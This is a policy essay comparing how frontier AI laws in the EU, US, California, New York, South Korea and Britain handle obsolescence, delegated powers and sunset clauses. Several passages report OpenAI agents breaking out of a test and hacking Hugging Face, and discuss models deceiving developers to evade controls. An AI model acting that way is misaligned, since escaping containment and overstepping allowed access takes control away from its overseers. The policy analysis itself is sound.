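OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face days earlier. According to Uuk's summary, it was unclear whether the Act covered the incident, because the Act generally exempts testing before release. The EU's law therefore has at least part of the weakness that a release-based British Act of 2023 would probably have had. Some European politicians read the Act more broadly. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said it requires companies to guard against losing control of their models, and blamed weak enforcement. More staff would help if Voss is right, but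 if the exemption applies, lawmakers will have to change the text.

The omnibus made one small provision for agents. An independent body seeking approval to check high-risk AI must now use a list of codes to state which types of system it is competent to assess. One code covers "emerging AI technologies" that no other code covers, including agentic AI, and the Commission can add more codes by delegated act.

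### The American order lasted 15 months

The United States acted faster than the EU and used a more flexible instrument, an executive order, which a president can issue without a vote in Congress. Biden's order of 30 October 2023 set an initial threshold of 10²⁶ operations and required the Secretary of Commerce to define which models companies had to report, and to revise that definition regularly. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have made developers of the largest models report every quarter, but it never finished the rule.

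President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. The Republican Party had promised this during the election campaign, accusing the order of hindering innovation and imposing left-wing ideas on AI. Neither complaint was that the threshold had gone out of date. The first known model to exceed the threshold, Grok-3, came out the following month, so nobody could see how well the reporting rule worked on the models it was meant to cover.

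*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes how the politics of AI regulation changed. In 2023 OpenAI was openly asking for a licensing system for powerful models. The federal government later opposed state laws on frontier AI because it feared that too much regulation would hold back development.

The order had very little lock-in, so officials could easily have corrected the threshold, but a new president could also remove the whole scheme with a signature. A British minister could have withdrawn voluntary guidance or a regulation almost as easily. An Act that fixes the main duties and lets ministers adjust only the threshold is somewhat slower to change, but it is harder for a new government to remove.

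### California's two bills

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that American states passed a record number of AI bills while federal policy turned towards deregulation. California's legislature passed its first major frontier AI bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down completely, and hire outside auditors every year. The state could have sued them if they broke the law and caused catastrophic harm.

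Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, partly for reasons that resemble the British government's. He warned in his veto message that the bill could create "a false sense of security" by focusing on the largest and most expensive models, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also wrote that "adaptability is critical" when regulating such a young technology.

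Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It uses the same threshold as SB 1047, 10²⁶ operations. If Newsom had mainly objected to that number, he would have had more reason to object in 2025, after DeepSeek had shown what developers could do with less compute. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers but, unlike SB 1047, it has no compulsory audits or shutdown requirement. Several large technology companies had fought SB 1047, whereas Anthropic endorsed SB 53. This suggests that the weight of the duties mattered more than the risk of obsolescence.

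Newsom could fairly say that California used the year after his veto well. A group of experts he chose studied frontier AI and recommended more transparency, and SB 53 followed much of their advice. This supports the argument for waiting until lawmakers know more, but gives little support to the argument that early laws go out of date, because the legislature kept the part of the vetoed bill most likely to do so.

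California's SB 53 is also harder to update than SB 1047, the earlier bill that Newsom vetoed. Under SB 1047, a state agency would have reset the compute threshold by regulation every year from 2027. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology reviews the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer every year, beginning by 1 January 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. The first review is still due, so there is no evidence yet on whether legislators will act on it.

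SB 53 counts compute better than earlier texts did. It includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, which is useful because developers now do more of their work after pre-training. It also replaced SB 1047's test of a model's cost with a test of its developer's size. The heaviest duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. This protects small businesses, but a well-funded start-up with few customers could train one of the world's most capable models and avoid most of the law.

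SB 53's definition of an incident may already be too narrow. It covers loss of control over a model only if this causes death or bodily injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, provided that the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not happen in an evaluation designed to provoke such behaviour. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they hacked Hugging Face, seven months after the law took effect, so the company's duty to report would depend on how officials read the clause on deception. The drafters knew about loss of control when they wrote the definition and chose to require an injury, so the definition looks more like a cautious compromise than a failure to foresee the technology.

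### New York and South Korea

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The original bill banned developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It also covered some cheaper models made by distillation, in which developers train a smaller model on a larger one's answers. This was a sensible response to a technical change, because distillation can pass on much of a large model's ability without a large training run.

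Technology companies lobbied against the bill, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended Act is much closer to California's. It drops the ban and cuts the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, but its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is shorter than the 15 days California allows for most incidents. The Act takes effect in January 2027, so New York rewrote it before any company had to follow it. Political bargaining explains the main changes better than new information about AI does.

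South Korea passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024 and brought it into force on 22 January 2026. The Act requires developers of the most powerful systems to assess and reduce risks, but leaves the compute threshold to a presidential decree, which the government can change without returning to the National Assembly. The first decree set the threshold at 10²⁶ floating-point operations. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least a year, so companies have had little reason so far to challenge the threshold.

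Biden's order is no longer in force, but California, New York and South Korea all use its threshold of 10²⁶. Hochul presented New York's amended law as building on California's. Each government can change its own figure, but a company that already follows the same rule elsewhere would have a reason to object to a change. This is some evidence that copying a threshold helps to entrench it, although 10²⁶ has not been in force long enough anywhere for a government to try to move away from it.

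### Did early laws keep models out of Europe?

Even a law that is easy to amend could do harm before it is amended if companies responded by withholding their products. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), looked for signs of this in 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers compared the date of each release in the United States with the dates in the EU and Britain, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for any difference.

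Companies delayed or withheld 11 per cent of the releases in the EU (about 41) and 7 per cent in Britain (about 26), a difference of roughly 15 releases in eight years. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26 per cent in the EU and 15 per cent in Britain.

These percentages give a small model the same weight as a company's best one. The delays were much less serious for the most capable models. Britain never had to wait for the model that ranked highest at the time on Epoch AI's index of abilities. The EU waited once, when Anthropic took 71 days to offer Claude 3 Opus there through its website, though European software developers could use it in their own products from the day of its American release.

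GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation, particularly data protection law. Companies were often unsure whether they could train models on personal data, and products that handled images, sound or live video ran into more trouble than text products. After leaving the EU, Britain kept data protection rules similar to the EU's. GovAI thinks the EU had more delays because its regulators enforced the rules more aggressively and took longer to explain how they applied to language models.

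Britain's 7 per cent happened without a frontier AI law, so the EU's 11 per cent does not measure the effect of having one. The EU had no such law in force for most of the period either, because its duties for general-purpose models applied only in the last ten months of the data. The Commission could not enforce those duties until after the data ended. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any release.

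Delays also became less common over time, and in the first five months of 2026 the four companies did not delay or withhold any public release in either market. This is weak evidence against the idea that the Act's new duties drove models away, although companies may behave differently now that the Commission can fine them. The study may overstate the effect of regulation, because the researchers relied partly on companies' public statements, and a company may prefer to blame regulation when a product is not ready. It may also understate the effect, because the researchers could not count products that companies abandoned before announcing them anywhere.

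A better test would compare releases before and after enforcement began in August 2026, using Britain as a control, and would also need to allow for American policy. GovAI notes that US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw its widely available Fable model and a version of Mythos offered only to selected organisations. It suggests that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation.

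## Can ministers keep a law current through delegated powers?

The European Commission can change its compute threshold without a new law, but it has not done so. British ministers, by contrast, wanted for years to update the country's cyber security rules but lacked adequate power to amend them.

### Regulations that ministers could not update

The Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 require organisations that run essential services, such as hospitals and drinking water, to protect their computer systems and report serious incidents. Ministers made the regulations under the European Communities Act 1972, which allowed them to implement EU law through regulations. Parliament repealed that Act when Britain left the EU, and ministers lost the power to bring new kinds of company under the rules.

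The effects appear in DSIT's *Memorandum from the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025), which the department wrote to justify the powers it wanted in a new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Organisations had come to rely on managed service providers, companies that run their customers' IT remotely. The 2018 rules did not cover these companies, even though, as a minister explained in a Lords debate published by Westminster Brief, they have deep access to their customers' systems. In 2024 criminals attacked one that handled payroll for the Ministry of Defence and exposed the records of 27,000 military personnel. DSIT presents the breach as a result of outdated regulations, which is possible, although regulated companies get hacked too.

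Amending the rules has been slow. Matt Western, a Labour MP, told the Commons that a consultation on them had started in January 2022, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Debate*. The government introduced the bill on 12 November 2025, and it was still before Parliament in early December 2026, almost five years after the consultation began.

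These rules were secondary legislation, which is supposed to be easy to change, but because ministers had no power to amend them, they were about as hard to change as an Act. DSIT now considers it "so impractical that it could be considered dangerous" to rely on primary legislation for such updates, though it was asking for powers at the time and so had a reason to put the point strongly. Ministers also took nearly four of the five years to introduce any bill, which suggests that they had other priorities as well as too little power. Still, the case supports the third premise of the government's 2023 argument, that Britain could not have corrected an outdated AI law quickly, at least if the law gave ministers no power to update it.

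### How a regulation becomes law

An Act that gives ministers a delegated power is called the "parent" or "enabling" Act. It sets out who may make regulations, what the regulations may cover and how Parliament will check them. The department then works out a policy, normally consults the people it will affect, and has lawyers draft the text. A committee of MPs and peers checks the regulations for drafting errors and for anything the parent Act does not allow.

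Under the negative procedure, a minister signs the regulations and they become law unless either House votes against them, usually within 40 days. Under the affirmative procedure, both Houses have to vote in favour.

| Route | Parliament's part | Usual time in Parliament |
|---|---|---|
| Negative procedure | Either House can object within 40 days | By convention, at least 21 days before the rules take effect |
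| Affirmative procedure | Both Houses must approve | Six weeks or more |
| Urgent affirmative procedure, where an Act allows it | Both Houses must approve afterwards, or the rules lapse | None before the rules take effect |
| Code of practice under the cyber bill | Ministers lay a draft for Parliament to consider | 40 days |

Preparing a change often takes longer than getting it through Parliament. If a minister consults for 12 weeks on a new compute threshold, spends another 12 replying and redrafting, and then needs 7 for the votes, the change takes 31 weeks, or about seven months. Skipping the consultation and using the negative procedure might cut that to a month or two. Heim and Koessler wanted officials to check a threshold every couple of months. The seven-month route is too slow for that schedule, but it could easily have corrected a figure that had been wrong since 2024.

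The cyber bill uses the slower affirmative procedure for most important changes. DSIT explains that ministers must consult and win votes in both Houses before they impose duties on companies or give regulators new functions. The negative procedure is for procedural changes and for raising the maximum fines in line with inflation. If an AI law divided powers the same way, a new compute threshold would need the affirmative procedure, because it would change which companies have duties.

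Parliament can almost never amend regulations, so it has to accept or reject them as they stand, and it nearly always accepts them. By the Hansard Society's count, it rejected fewer than 20 out of roughly 170,000 instruments in the 65 years from 1950. The Commons last rejected one in 1979, over the price of paraffin. When the Lords merely delayed a cut to tax credits in 2015, the government asked Lord Strathclyde, a former Conservative leader of the House, to review their powers, and he proposed letting the Commons overrule them. Ministers sometimes withdraw a draft that is likely to meet opposition, so the count understates Parliament's influence. But a minister whose government has a majority can be fairly confident that a new threshold will pass.

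Henry VIII powers, which let ministers change Acts by regulation, are named after a 1539 statute that gave the king's proclamations the force of law. Modern ones often cover routine matters. One in the cyber bill lets ministers change what must go into their regular reports on how the legislation is working. A more debatable one concerns the code of practice, which gives companies practical guidance on meeting their duties. Ministers can issue the code after Parliament has had 40 days to consider a draft, but they could amend that procedure by regulation. DSIT's example is a 40-day wait that becomes unworkable and makes the code less useful. Both Houses would have to approve any change, including one that cut their own time for scrutiny.

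Codes suit technical detail that changes often. An AI code could describe how to isolate a model during a test, and a developer with a better method could use that instead. Kanishka Narayan, now the AI minister, told MPs that the bill's codes would set out ways to comply but not the only ways, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Sixth sitting) Debate* (2026). This avoids writing the training methods of 2023 into law. But a company that follows its own method cannot be sure the regulator will accept it.

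### How AI agents got into the cyber bill

The bill, which did not start as an AI law, extends the 2018 rules to managed service providers, large data centres and companies that control large amounts of electricity demand. It requires a first report of a serious incident within 24 hours and a full report within 72. Clause 29 lets ministers update or replace the 2018 rules by regulation, and Narayan called it the "key pillar of the Bill's future-proofing powers" (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 29*, 2026).

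Backbenchers saw that they could use the same power for AI. *Alex Sobel's amendment*, published by ControlAI, which campaigns for controls on advanced AI, describes the Labour MP's proposal to let regulations under clause 29 give ministers "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, in an emergency. The bill left the Commons on 16 June 2026 without any such power.

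Peers tried next, in August, when Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the digital services the bill covers, as UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) shows. They wanted to find out whether ministers thought the existing wording already included language models and AI agents. Clement-Jones also proposed a new clause on inspection and enforcement powers for the AI Security Institute. When the Lords discussed the bill in committee on 1 and 3 September, ministers resisted bringing AI developers into it.

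The government changed course within six weeks. On 12 October, Narayan told Parliament that it was considering how the bill could protect essential services against AI-driven cyber attacks and loss of control (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). He mentioned reports of near misses, where something goes wrong but does no serious harm. The government tabled an amendment on 19 October, with regulations and a consultation to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The Lords agreed to the new clause on 26 October, 53 days after the committee finished.

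Parliament can evidently move quickly when a suitable bill is already going through, as the EU did when it added its ban on sexual deepfakes to the digital omnibus. A minister who wanted such a ban a year after the bill became law would have needed another bill or a power broad enough to impose it by regulation.

### Whom the clause covers

The clause contains no threshold based on training compute. It leaves ministers to define in regulations both "AI agent" and what it means to lose "oversight or control" of one. Developers have no duties under the clause until ministers make those regulations.

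Smith (2026) explains in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that an AI developer anywhere in the world could count as a "critical supplier" if an energy company or a data centre relies on its model. Ministers could then use regulations to have the developer inspected, have its systems tested or make it test its own models, and to penalise it for refusing.

The power to regulate foreign companies follows the design of the original bill. DSIT says that ministers may regulate companies "whether or not established in the UK" if they carry on an essential activity in the country or provide something without which that activity would risk disruption. Britain could hardly regulate frontier AI without this power, since most leading developers are American or Chinese.

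Suppose a water company uses an AI agent to control its pumps. If the agent stops obeying instructions, thousands of homes might lose their water, so the agent's developer is a plausible critical supplier. If the company uses the same model only to write its newsletter, a failure would not interrupt the water supply. The bill's general scheme depends on what people use a model for and how much they rely on it. This approach should go out of date more slowly than a compute threshold, because it does not depend on how developers train the model.

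The bill also limits what ministers can do with their general power:

- The regulations must serve the purposes in clause 29, such as reducing risks to the systems behind essential activities or limiting the damage from a failure.
- An activity counts as essential only if the economy or the day-to-day functioning of society depends on it, in all or part of the country.
- Any scheme of fines must include a right of appeal.
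- The maximum fine for a business is £17 million or 10 per cent of annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The maximum fine is £17 million or 10 per cent of turnover, whichever is higher. A business with a turnover of £100 million could therefore be fined up to £17 million. The percentage sets the maximum once turnover passes £170 million, so a company with a turnover of £5 billion could be fined up to £500 million. Ministers can raise the £17 million in line with inflation, but they cannot raise the 10 per cent by regulation. Parliament has fixed the limit of the penalty and left much of the offence to be defined later, which is reasonable if the technology is changing faster than prices.

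The bill also gives ministers a quicker power for emergencies. They can order a regulated company to take particular steps in the interests of national security, without new regulations or a vote. But the company must already be within the scheme, so ministers could not use such an order to fill a gap in the definition of an AI agent.

### The case against skeleton bills

A skeleton bill leaves most of its substance to secondary legislation. Two House of Lords committees criticised the practice in reports published together in November 2021: *Democracy Denied?*, from the Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee, and *Government by Diktat*, from the Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee. *Democracy Denied?* argued that governments should use skeleton bills only in the most exceptional circumstances and should justify each one openly. The reports' main objection was constitutional.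 MPs and peers can amend a bill line by line, but they can only accept or reject the regulations that later set out the policy.

The cyber bill as a whole sets out definitions, deadlines and thresholds, so it is not a skeleton bill. For example, it covers data centres from 1 megawatt of capacity, or from 10 megawatts if they serve only their owner. The AI clause is much closer to a skeleton because it leaves its two most important terms blank.

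Ministers also tabled the AI clause late, on 19 October. The two Lords committees best placed to examine a wide power had already reported on the bill, the Constitution Committee in its *3rd Report* (2026) on 1 July and the Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee in its *7th Report* (2026) on 21 July, almost three months before the clause. Their reports can prompt amendments, and one of those that UK Parliament published for the committee stage responds to a recommendation in the *7th Report*. Ministers were slower to answer the Constitution Committee. Its page at UK Parliament lists their reply on 20 October, nearly 16 weeks after its report and a day after they tabled the clause. Lord Strathclyde, who now chairs the committee, answered two days later.

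Before the Lords debate, Smith complained that it was likely to be the only real chance to examine the clause. The timetable largely supports this. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* shows that MPs held their last full debates on the bill in June. The Lords added the clause afterwards, so the Commons must also agree to it, but MPs usually deal with Lords amendments in a single short debate. A week is very little time to consider a power over some of the world's largest companies.

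Smith also objects that regulatory friction is already delaying British access to new models. The article relies on GovAI's study, but in that study Britain never had to wait for the top-ranked model. Still, a developer that sells little to British hospitals or power companies might decide the market is not worth an inspection.

### How much can a minister's definition do?

The government responds to the charge of excessive discretion by saying that it has drawn the bill's powers narrowly. DSIT argues that the purposes written into the bill ensure that ministers can use the powers only for cyber security and resilience. A recent case about protests suggests that courts take such limits seriously.

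The police can impose conditions on a protest that may cause "serious disruption", and an Act of 2022 let the Home Secretary define that term by regulation. In 2023 Suella Braverman, then Home Secretary, made regulations under which anything "more than minor" could count as serious. Peers had rejected the same wording when the government tried to put it in a bill earlier that year, but both Houses approved the regulations. The campaign group Liberty challenged them, and in May 2024 the High Court ruled them unlawful because a power to explain what "serious" means does not let a minister change its meaning. The Court of Appeal agreed in May 2025.

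The same reasoning would presumably stop a minister from defining every software fault as a loss of control over an AI agent. But the protest rules had been in force for almost a year before the first judgment, and for nearly two years before the appeal ended. Parliament's votes had not stopped them, so here the wording of the parent Act protected the public better than the affirmative procedure did.

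Firms also face uncertainty until ministers set the definitions. Defining an AI agent as software that uses tools to carry out a long task without approval at each step would cover the products that worried ministers in 2026, while defining it as any software that acts without a person's approval would also cover older programs that balance an electricity grid or block suspicious payments. A company deciding in December 2026 whether to sell software that acts without approval to a British hospital cannot tell which definition ministers will choose.

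Small differences in wording can greatly change what a duty covers. Baroness Neville-Jones, a former chair of the Joint Intelligence Committee, wanted the bill to define an incident as an event "likely to have" a harmful effect, where the government had written "capable of having". An agent that escapes a test environment, does nothing and returns is capable of causing harm but may not be likely to. Her wording would spare companies many pointless reports, but they would also not have to report some of the near misses that Narayan wants to hear about.

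Consultation should help with this, since developers can point out an unworkable definition before it becomes law. But the bill only requires ministers to consult whoever they consider appropriate, so they could hear mostly from the companies they intend to regulate. Those companies know the technology best and have the most to gain from a narrow definition.

### The Online Safety Act took its time

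The Online Safety Act 2023 is a test of how quickly Britain can use delegated powers to regulate technology companies, because it left a great deal to ministers' regulations and to codes written by Ofcom, the communications regulator. The Act requires social media companies and search engines to protect users from illegal content, and children from other harmful material. It received royal assent on 26 October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit.

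| Step | Date | Time since royal assent |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom begins consulting on illegal content | November 2023 | 2 weeks |
| Ministers lay draft regulations on the thresholds for the largest services | December 2024 | Nearly 14 months |
| Those thresholds take effect | February 2025 | 16 months |
| Companies' duties on illegal content begin | March 2025 | Nearly 17 months |
| Companies' main duties to protect children begin | July 2025 | 21 months |

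Parliament caused little of this delay. Ofcom published its advice on the threshold regulations in March 2024, but ministers did not lay a draft until nine months later, after a general election. The regulations then spent about ten weeks in Parliament, over Christmas. Even after they took effect, Ofcom postponed its list of the services above the thresholds because the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, had challenged the regulations in court.

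Peers had changed the bill so that ministers could put a small but dangerous website in the top category, which carries the heaviest duties. Ministers did not use that flexibility, and the thresholds in those regulations all depended on size. To qualify, a service must have a system that recommends content and more than 34 million monthly users in Britain, or more than 7 million if users can also forward content to each other. Small forums that encourage suicide therefore stayed outside the category.

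Writing the first set of rules takes longer than changing them later, because the regulator starts from nothing. In September 2025 ministers announced that they would add encouraging serious self-harm to the Act's list of priority offences, which companies must work hardest to prevent, and the change took effect four months later, in January 2026. That was reasonably quick, but the change was easy because it added an existing crime to an existing list and hardly anyone opposed it.

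If Parliament had passed a frontier AI Act in November 2023 and ministers had moved as fast as they did under the Online Safety Act, the first compute threshold would have taken effect around March 2025. By then OpenAI had released o1 and xAI had released Grok-3. Officials could have taken account of reasoning models before any company had to comply, so the first threshold would probably have been less out of date than one written into the Act. But no duty that depended on the threshold would have applied in the 16 months before it took effect.

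Ministers can also fail to use a power at all. The Digital Economy Act 2017 required pornographic websites to check that their users were adults, but left ministers to decide when the requirement would begin. They postponed it repeatedly and dropped it in October 2019. Comparable checks became compulsory only in July 2025, under the Online Safety Act. Most of the cyber bill also takes effect on dates that ministers choose without a vote in Parliament. This arrangement is normal and gives the government time to prepare regulations and guidance, but it means that Parliament could pass an AI clause that never takes effect.

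### Beyond the parent Act

Delegated powers work only within the subject that Parliament chose. The Online Safety Act covers search services, pornography and services on which users share content with one another. A chatbot that only talks to one user at a time and does not search the web generally falls outside it. Parliament was still debating the bill when ChatGPT became popular, so the law had this gap almost as soon as it was finished. Ministers could add offences to the Act's lists, but that would not have brought these chatbots under it. In February 2026 the government announced that it would close the gap with new legislation.

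The AI agent clause probably has a similar limit. Ministers designed it for a bill about essential services, and the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) lists hospitals and utilities among the services to be protected. A developer testing an unreleased model has not supplied it to a hospital or anybody else. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July and hacked Hugging Face, but this did not put British water supplies at risk. If regulations covered such tests, a company could argue in court that they went beyond the Act, and it might well win. A general duty on developers to contain their models during training would be less open to legal challenge in an Act written for that purpose.

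The wording of a sentence or two in a 2023 frontier AI law would have determined how far ministers could update it. If the Act had let them "change the amount of training compute" that brings a model within the law, they could have raised or lowered the threshold as often as they liked, but they could not have replaced it with a test of what a model can do, or added inference compute to the measure.

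If the Act had let ministers "specify descriptions of AI system that could pose a serious risk to public safety", that power would have covered reasoning models, agents and small models trained on biological data, and ministers would not have needed to foresee any of them. But it would also have been the sort of clause that the Lords committees condemned in 2021, because a company reading the Act could not have told whether the Act applied to it.

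Parliament could have narrowed the second version without losing much of its range. The Act might have listed the kinds of serious harm it covered, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control, and set the main duties and maximum fines itself. It might also have required ministers to publish the evidence for each change, and kept the affirmative procedure for any change that extended the law to new companies.

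## Do sunset and review clauses prevent lock-in?

Giving officials the power to update a rule does not make them use it, as the EU's compute threshold shows. Legislators can put pressure on them with a sunset clause, under which a law expires on a set date unless someone renews it. A review clause is milder. It requires somebody to reassess the law by a set date, but the law does not expire.

### What happens if nobody acts

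Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, a study of American practice, points out that temporary laws formally differ from permanent ones only in that they end if the legislature does nothing. This matters because passing a bill takes time and votes, whereas people can often stop one by delaying it. Delay helps those who want to keep an outdated rule if the law is permanent, but under a sunset clause it helps those who want to be rid of the law, whether or not it is outdated.

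British Acts use several kinds of sunset clause. All of the Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Act 2014 except a technical final section was due to expire on 31 December 2016. Parliament can also set an end date for a single provision. The Counter-Terrorism and Security Act 2015 extended the data that phone and internet companies had to keep, and that extension was to end on the same day as the 2014 Act, while most of the 2015 Act had no end date. Under periodic renewal, powers lapse at regular intervals unless Parliament votes to continue them.

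A duty to review a law, on its own, leaves the law unchanged unless the legislature acts. If California's legislature ignores the yearly review of its frontier AI definitions, those definitions stay as they are.

### Data retention: a stopgap that led to a fuller law

In April 2014 the EU's highest court struck down the directive behind Britain's rules on keeping records of phone calls and internet use. The police relied on these records, so ministers rushed the 2014 Act through Parliament in July, within about a week of publishing the bill. They included the sunset clause because MPs and peers had so little time to debate it.

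The Act also required a review of investigatory powers. David Anderson, then the independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, published a long report in June 2015 and recommended that judges approve surveillance warrants. The government produced a draft bill that November, and a committee of both Houses examined it before ministers introduced the final version. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 became law in November 2016 and replaced the old data retention sections on 30 December, a day before they would have expired.

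The new Act made substantive changes to the law. For example, Judicial Commissioners, who are current or former senior judges, have to approve a minister's order to a company to retain data. The deadline forced the government to bring a bill, and the review gave Parliament proposals to put in it. Without the deadline, ministers might well have left the 2014 Act alone, since it gave them the powers they wanted.

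But the 2016 Act repeated some of the 2014 Act's faults. In July 2015 the High Court ruled against the earlier Act's main data retention section, partly because it neither limited data access to cases of serious crime nor required a court or independent body to approve access first. In April 2018 the same court found both faults in the 2016 Act. The appeal over the 2014 Act was still running when that Act ended, and Privacy International's *After Watson* reports that the government argued the court could dismiss the case because Parliament had repealed the law.

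The 2016 Act has no general expiry date, but it required the Home Secretary to report, after about five and a half years, on how it was working. The report came out in February 2023, and Parliament amended the Act in April 2024. A review clause can therefore lead to changes without the threat of expiry, at least when the government wants them. In this case, the security services wanted changes because they found some of the 2016 safeguards slow and burdensome.

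### Control orders: six renewals and an election

Under the Prevention of Terrorism Act 2005, the Home Secretary could impose curfews, electronic tags and other restrictions on terrorism suspects whom prosecutors could not put on trial. The powers lapsed after a year unless both Houses renewed them.

Parliament renewed the control order powers in the Prevention of Terrorism Act 2005 every year from 2006 to 2011. The Home Office (2007) made one renewal order on 6 March 2007, four days before the powers would have expired. The order did little more than move the expiry date by a year, and the Home Office (2009) used much the same wording two years later. MPs could not amend these renewal orders. In March 2010 they renewed the powers by 206 votes to 85, according to UK Parliament's *Commons renews control orders under 2005 Terrorism Act* (2010). Critics had asked for the independent reviewer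 to report on control orders at least a month before each debate, according to the UK Government's reply to them.

Judges changed the system more than these votes did. In 2007 the House of Lords ruled that 18-hour curfews were unlawful, and in 2009 it ruled that suspects had to know enough of the case against them to answer it. Parliament replaced control orders only after the 2010 election brought in a coalition whose parties had criticised them. The last renewal, in March 2011, ran only to 31 December, and Baroness Neville-Jones, then security minister, called it "limited and temporary" in the debate published as Parallel Parliament's *Prevention of Terrorism Act 2005* (2011). The replacement, which Parliament passed that December, limited each set of restrictions to two years and removed the power to make suspects move to another town, a power Parliament restored in 2015.

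The annual votes may have had some effect, since they made ministers defend the orders in public. But five years of votes did not produce a better law, which came only under a new government.

### Coronavirus powers: routine votes, real cuts

The Coronavirus Act 2020 became law on 25 March 2020 after a few days in Parliament. Most of it was due to expire after two years. Some MPs wanted an earlier date, and the government offered them a vote every six months as a compromise (Fowler 2021, *Coronavirus Act renewal*). If the Commons voted against renewal, ministers would have to end the temporary powers within 21 days, except those held by the devolved governments.

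| Vote in the Commons | Result |
|---|---|
| September 2020 | Renewed by 330 votes to 24 |
| March 2021 | Renewed by 484 votes to 76 |
| October 2021 | Renewed without a recorded vote |

MPs had 90 minutes for the September 2020 debate. They had longer in March 2021 but also had to consider several other pandemic measures. Both times the Speaker selected no amendments, so MPs had to keep all the temporary powers or none. *Parliament's One‐Year Review of the Coronavirus Act 2020* (Lock, Grez Hidalgo and de Londras, 2021) found that this all-or-none choice made rejection very unlikely. Matt Hancock, the Health Secretary, warned that without the Act people would lose protection from eviction and part of their sick pay. MPs could have used the 21 days to pass a new Act containing the parts they liked. Dawn Butler, a Labour MP, had drafted one, but the Commons gave her bill no time.

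The government published its report for the March debate only three days beforehand, and the report wrongly stated that ministers were ending rules on keeping fingerprints and DNA profiles. The government corrected the error in April, after the vote. A Commons committee later criticised the "take it or leave it" votes. New Law Journal (2022) reports that the committee also asked governments to explain how they had decided how long an emergency law would last.

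The results were better than the debates. By late November 2021 ministers had ended or were ending half of the 40 temporary non-devolved powers, according to Parallel Parliament's *Draft Coronavirus Act 2020 (Early Expiry) (No.2) Regulations 2021 Debate* (2021). They gave up some shortly before a vote, including powers to relax social care duties and to detain mental health patients more easily. Fowler thinks they did this partly to persuade MPs to renew the rest. The Act also required ministers to report on each power every two months, which made it harder to keep unused ones.

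Another 17 provisions expired on 24 March 2022, as the Department of Health and Social Care's *Two Monthly Report on the status on the non-devolved provisions* (2022) records. Ministers extended the rules on remote court hearings for up to six months while Parliament made them permanent in another Act. The last temporary non-devolved powers ended that September. So the sunset clause removed most of what the country no longer needed, and Parliament kept at least one change that had proved useful.

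But the clause could affect only the Act that contained it. Ministers had ordered the lockdowns under a public health Act of 1984, which had no expiry date. By October 2021 they had made only 26 of their 513 sets of coronavirus regulations under the 2020 Act. Similarly, a sunset clause in a frontier AI Act would not have affected an outdated AI rule in data protection law.

The pandemic is also an imperfect guide to AI because people expected the emergency to end. A deadline works well for removing powers that have become unnecessary. An outdated AI law would usually need rewriting instead, so the data retention case is a closer comparison.

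### The case for temporary laws

Gersen's main argument for temporary laws is that they help legislators correct mistakes. Legislators who act on a new risk are more likely than usual to get the law wrong, because they know little about the risk and may be frightened. If they have to decide again later, they can use what they have learned since. Investors in start-ups do something similar when they pay in stages and decide at each stage whether to continue. On this view, ministers who thought they knew too little about AI in 2023 could have passed a temporary law instead of none.

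A second vote can also make lobbyists more honest. If an AI company expects to return to the same committee in two years, it risks its credibility by playing down the dangers of its models now.

Ranchordás, a law professor, goes further in *Innovation Experimentalism in the Age of the Sharing Economy*, a paper about companies such as Uber and Airbnb, and recommends experimental rules. These last for a fixed period, apply to a limited group and end with an evaluation. The trial should be shorter where an industry changes quickly, but long enough to produce meaningful results. A British trial might have required some AI developers to undergo outside safety tests and compared them with the others. The comparison would have been crude with only a handful of developers, although Ranchordás (2015) argues that "some facts will be better than none" in response to this sort of worry in *The Innovation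 State*.

Ranchordás also proposes sunrise clauses, under which a rule takes effect only on a later date and once certain conditions are met. In 2023, Parliament could have passed rules on AI agents that would take effect once developers started selling agents that worked for hours without supervision. Companies would have had warning, but the drafters would have needed to foresee agents well enough to describe that condition.

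The evidence on whether legislators learn from a second vote is mixed. In Gersen's examples, Congress renewed a tax credit for hiring disadvantaged workers despite extensive evidence that it barely affected hiring, but thoroughly revised its toxic waste law when the law came up for renewal in 1986. Kysar (2011) is more sceptical and argues that sunset clauses do not tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Many American states adopted sunset clauses for government agencies in the 1970s, and the Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* suggests that the early reviews removed some agencies of little value before the process became routine.

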